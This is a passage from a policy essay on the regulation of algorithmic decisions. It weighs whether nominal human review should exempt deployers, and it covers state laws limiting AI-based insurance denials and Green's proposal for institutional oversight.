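This is a good argument against giving legal credit for human involvement as such, but it doesn't justify leaving accurate software unregulated. An AI that is right 98% of the time wrongly decides 200 of every 10,000 cases, and the people affected need some way to find out and object. Claims of superior accuracy also deserve scrutiny, because software that does well on average may do badly for a small group or after conditions change.

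### Reasons for wanting a person besides accuracy

People may want a human involved even if she makes more mistakes than the software, partly because they want someone to be accountable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for autonomous weapons. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to human reasons, and "tracing" requires that its behaviour lead back to someone who understood the system and could influence it. The book applies both to Indian ration shops that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and finds that they met neither condition. The system did not follow the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible when someone went without food.

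A clerk at the counter who couldn't override the machine would not satisfy the tracing condition, but a senior official who understood the system and could change its rules might, even without seeing an individual case. Accountability therefore requires someone with power over the system, but that person need not review each output.

Another reason is the right to be heard. An applicant may want to explain that a debt was her former husband's, and a reviewer who only checks her file gives her no chance to do so. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which being able to contest a decision made it seem fairer, but which found no evidence that human oversight did. Perceptions of fairness don't settle what is fair, but the result suggests that review by someone the applicant cannot address is a poor substitute for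 letting her respond.

Unusual cases are the best reason for giving a person real discretion before a decision is made. Software applies patterns or rules that someone set in advance. A housing officer can see that a tenant missed three payments only because he was in hospital, and that the missed payments are weak evidence of whether he will pay in future. But she has to know about the hospital stay and have permission to depart from the usual rule. Reviewing thousands of routine files could leave her less time for such cases.

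### Designs that depend less on the reviewer

Legislators have several alternatives to exempting every decision that a person reviewed. The table compares what a company would gain from a nominal review under each alternative.

| Design | What nominal review gains the company | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Broad coverage, with lighter duties for assisted decisions | Relief from the heavier duties only | People may receive many notices about minor uses of AI |
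| Presumed coverage, with a published rebuttal | An exemption, but only if it publishes a claim that others can dispute | Rebuttals may be too vague to check |
| Exemption only if the deployer proves that review works | Nothing, if the proof is sound | Testing costs money, and some decisions have no agreed right answer |
| Human review on request after an adverse outcome | Nothing before the decision, but the later review may also be nominal | Few people ask for it |
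| Ban on AI as the sole basis for denial | Possibly permission to deny, if the law does not define review | A second, trivial reason may be enough |

Colorado's failed Senate Bill 25-318 would have set lighter duties for decisions that AI only assists. This approach seems the best starting point because it keeps the notice requirement, which costs little and does not depend on how good the human reviewer is.

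The brief justifications in the federal inventory show that a published rebuttal helps only if it contains facts, such as the number of cases per reviewer and any test results. Companies might reasonably want to keep some of this confidential, and could then publish a summary and give the regulator the rest.

A stronger rule would make the deployer prove that its human review works, though this is difficult where nobody knows the right decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the AI Act for making developers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The deployer should carry the burden of proof because it sets the reviewers' workload and instructions, but it will need the developer to disclose where the system tends to fail.

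A small employer with 40 applicants a year could never plant enough errors to prove that its recruiter reviews the software's output effectively. It should be able to accept the ordinary duties instead. This is tolerable if those duties are to provide notice and an appeal, but it would be harsh to bar the employer from using the software because it could not prove effective review.

If humans review decisions only on request, they don't have to check thousands of correct ones. Green objects that people must then ask for review after the decision has already harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The nursing-facility denials support his objection, because patients and doctors appealed only 18% of them even though nearly all the appeals succeeded.

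Businesses object to the cost. Crenshaw argues that small firms may have no independent reviewer, and that companies with thousands of adverse outcomes need AI to help with the reviews. He also opposes pausing an adverse outcome during a 45-day review, which could delay a landlord's decision not to renew a lease. The point about small firms is persuasive. For companies that need AI's help, regulators could let reviewers use software to find documents but hide the original score from them.

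### Bans on AI as the sole basis for denial

Several US states have chosen the last design in the table for health insurance. KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* lists 2024 laws on insurers' use of AI in California and Illinois, and 2025 laws in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) adds laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. States passed the 2026 laws despite a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump sought to pre-empt most state regulation of AI.

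These laws require human involvement, so an insurer cannot avoid them by adding a doctor to the decision process. If the doctor's review is inadequate, the insurer may have broken the law. The wording of the law determines how easily an insurer can formally comply without a meaningful review.

Under Nebraska's statute, as published by FindLaw, an AI algorithm "shall not be the sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. If a doctor signs a denial only because the software recommended it, the software arguably remains the sole basis, because her signature adds no reason of its own. But she might avoid the ban by glancing at a diagnosis code and citing that too. Such a ban would do little to stop doctors from spending 1.2 seconds on a claim, as Cigna's allegedly did, if the insurer could cite any second reason.

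Other states specify more. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, describe these requirements:

- Indiana requires a health professional to review the patient's medical record before an insurer relies on AI to "downcode" a claim, which means paying it at a cheaper rate than the provider billed.
- Utah will require professionals to use independent medical judgement that AI recommendations do not dictate.
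- Georgia will require a licensed provider to review and approve a denial, which seems the easiest of the three to satisfy with a nominal check.

Washington lets only licensed health professionals deny a request as medically unnecessary, and it requires insurers to report how many prior authorization requests they denied with the aid of AI. Maryland requires insurers to state in quarterly reports whether they used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. A 2026 Maryland law also lets the state's insurance commissioner investigate sharp rises in denials. The reporting duties in both states apply regardless of how well the doctor reviewed the case.

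Most of these laws restrict denials but not approvals. Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) notes that AI may approve requests under certain conditions. The distinction is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can harm a patient. But if software approves the easy cases, a doctor knows that it did not approve any of the files she receives, and she may start by assuming that something is wrong with the request.

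The approach would be harder to apply to hiring or housing. A doctor has professional training, a licence she could lose and a medical record to consult. Most recruiters and letting agents have no comparable standard for an independent decision, so a ban on solely automated rejections would need to define one.

### Green's proposal for institutional oversight

Green's two-stage proposal for government agencies would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the agency that wants to use an algorithm.

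First, an agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If only one of these is true, people should still decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

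An agency that plans to combine people and software must then test the combination before using it. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would do the job. The agency must also plan to monitor the staff afterwards, for example by checking their overrides of the software for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and needs democratic approval. A city department might seek approval from the city council, as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already must before using surveillance technology. A federal agency could invite public comments and respond to them. Leaders who had approved a system without evidence that staff could oversee it would then find it harder to blame the staff.

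Later work mostly accepts Green's diagnosis but disagrees about the remedy. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* agrees that current policy makes doubtful assumptions about human judgement but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard. This is compatible with Green's view, since he does not want algorithms to run unsupervised. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) extends his approach to courts, arguing that judges may lack full control over these systems and that dedicated oversight bodies should share responsibility.

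One weakness of the proposal is that an experiment can show whether caseworkers notice a miscalculated benefit, but not how many needless investigations of families are acceptable to find one more child in danger. A report full of test results could make that choice look more scientific than it is. Democratic approval would help with the choice, but a council might approve a popular system that treats a minority badly.

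Green's default is also stricter on software than on people. An agency would need evidence to introduce an algorithm but none to continue with officials who may be making more mistakes. This is partly justified because a fault in software can affect every case at once, but if the algorithm would have prevented wrongful refusals, a long approval process lets them continue.

Private companies have no council to approve their systems, and a public vote on every bank's credit model would be impractical. Legislators could still apply the first stage to them. A lender that wanted an exemption because its officers review each score would have to test those officers and show the regulator that they correct more errors than they introduce. Until it did, it would have the same duties as a lender with no reviewers.
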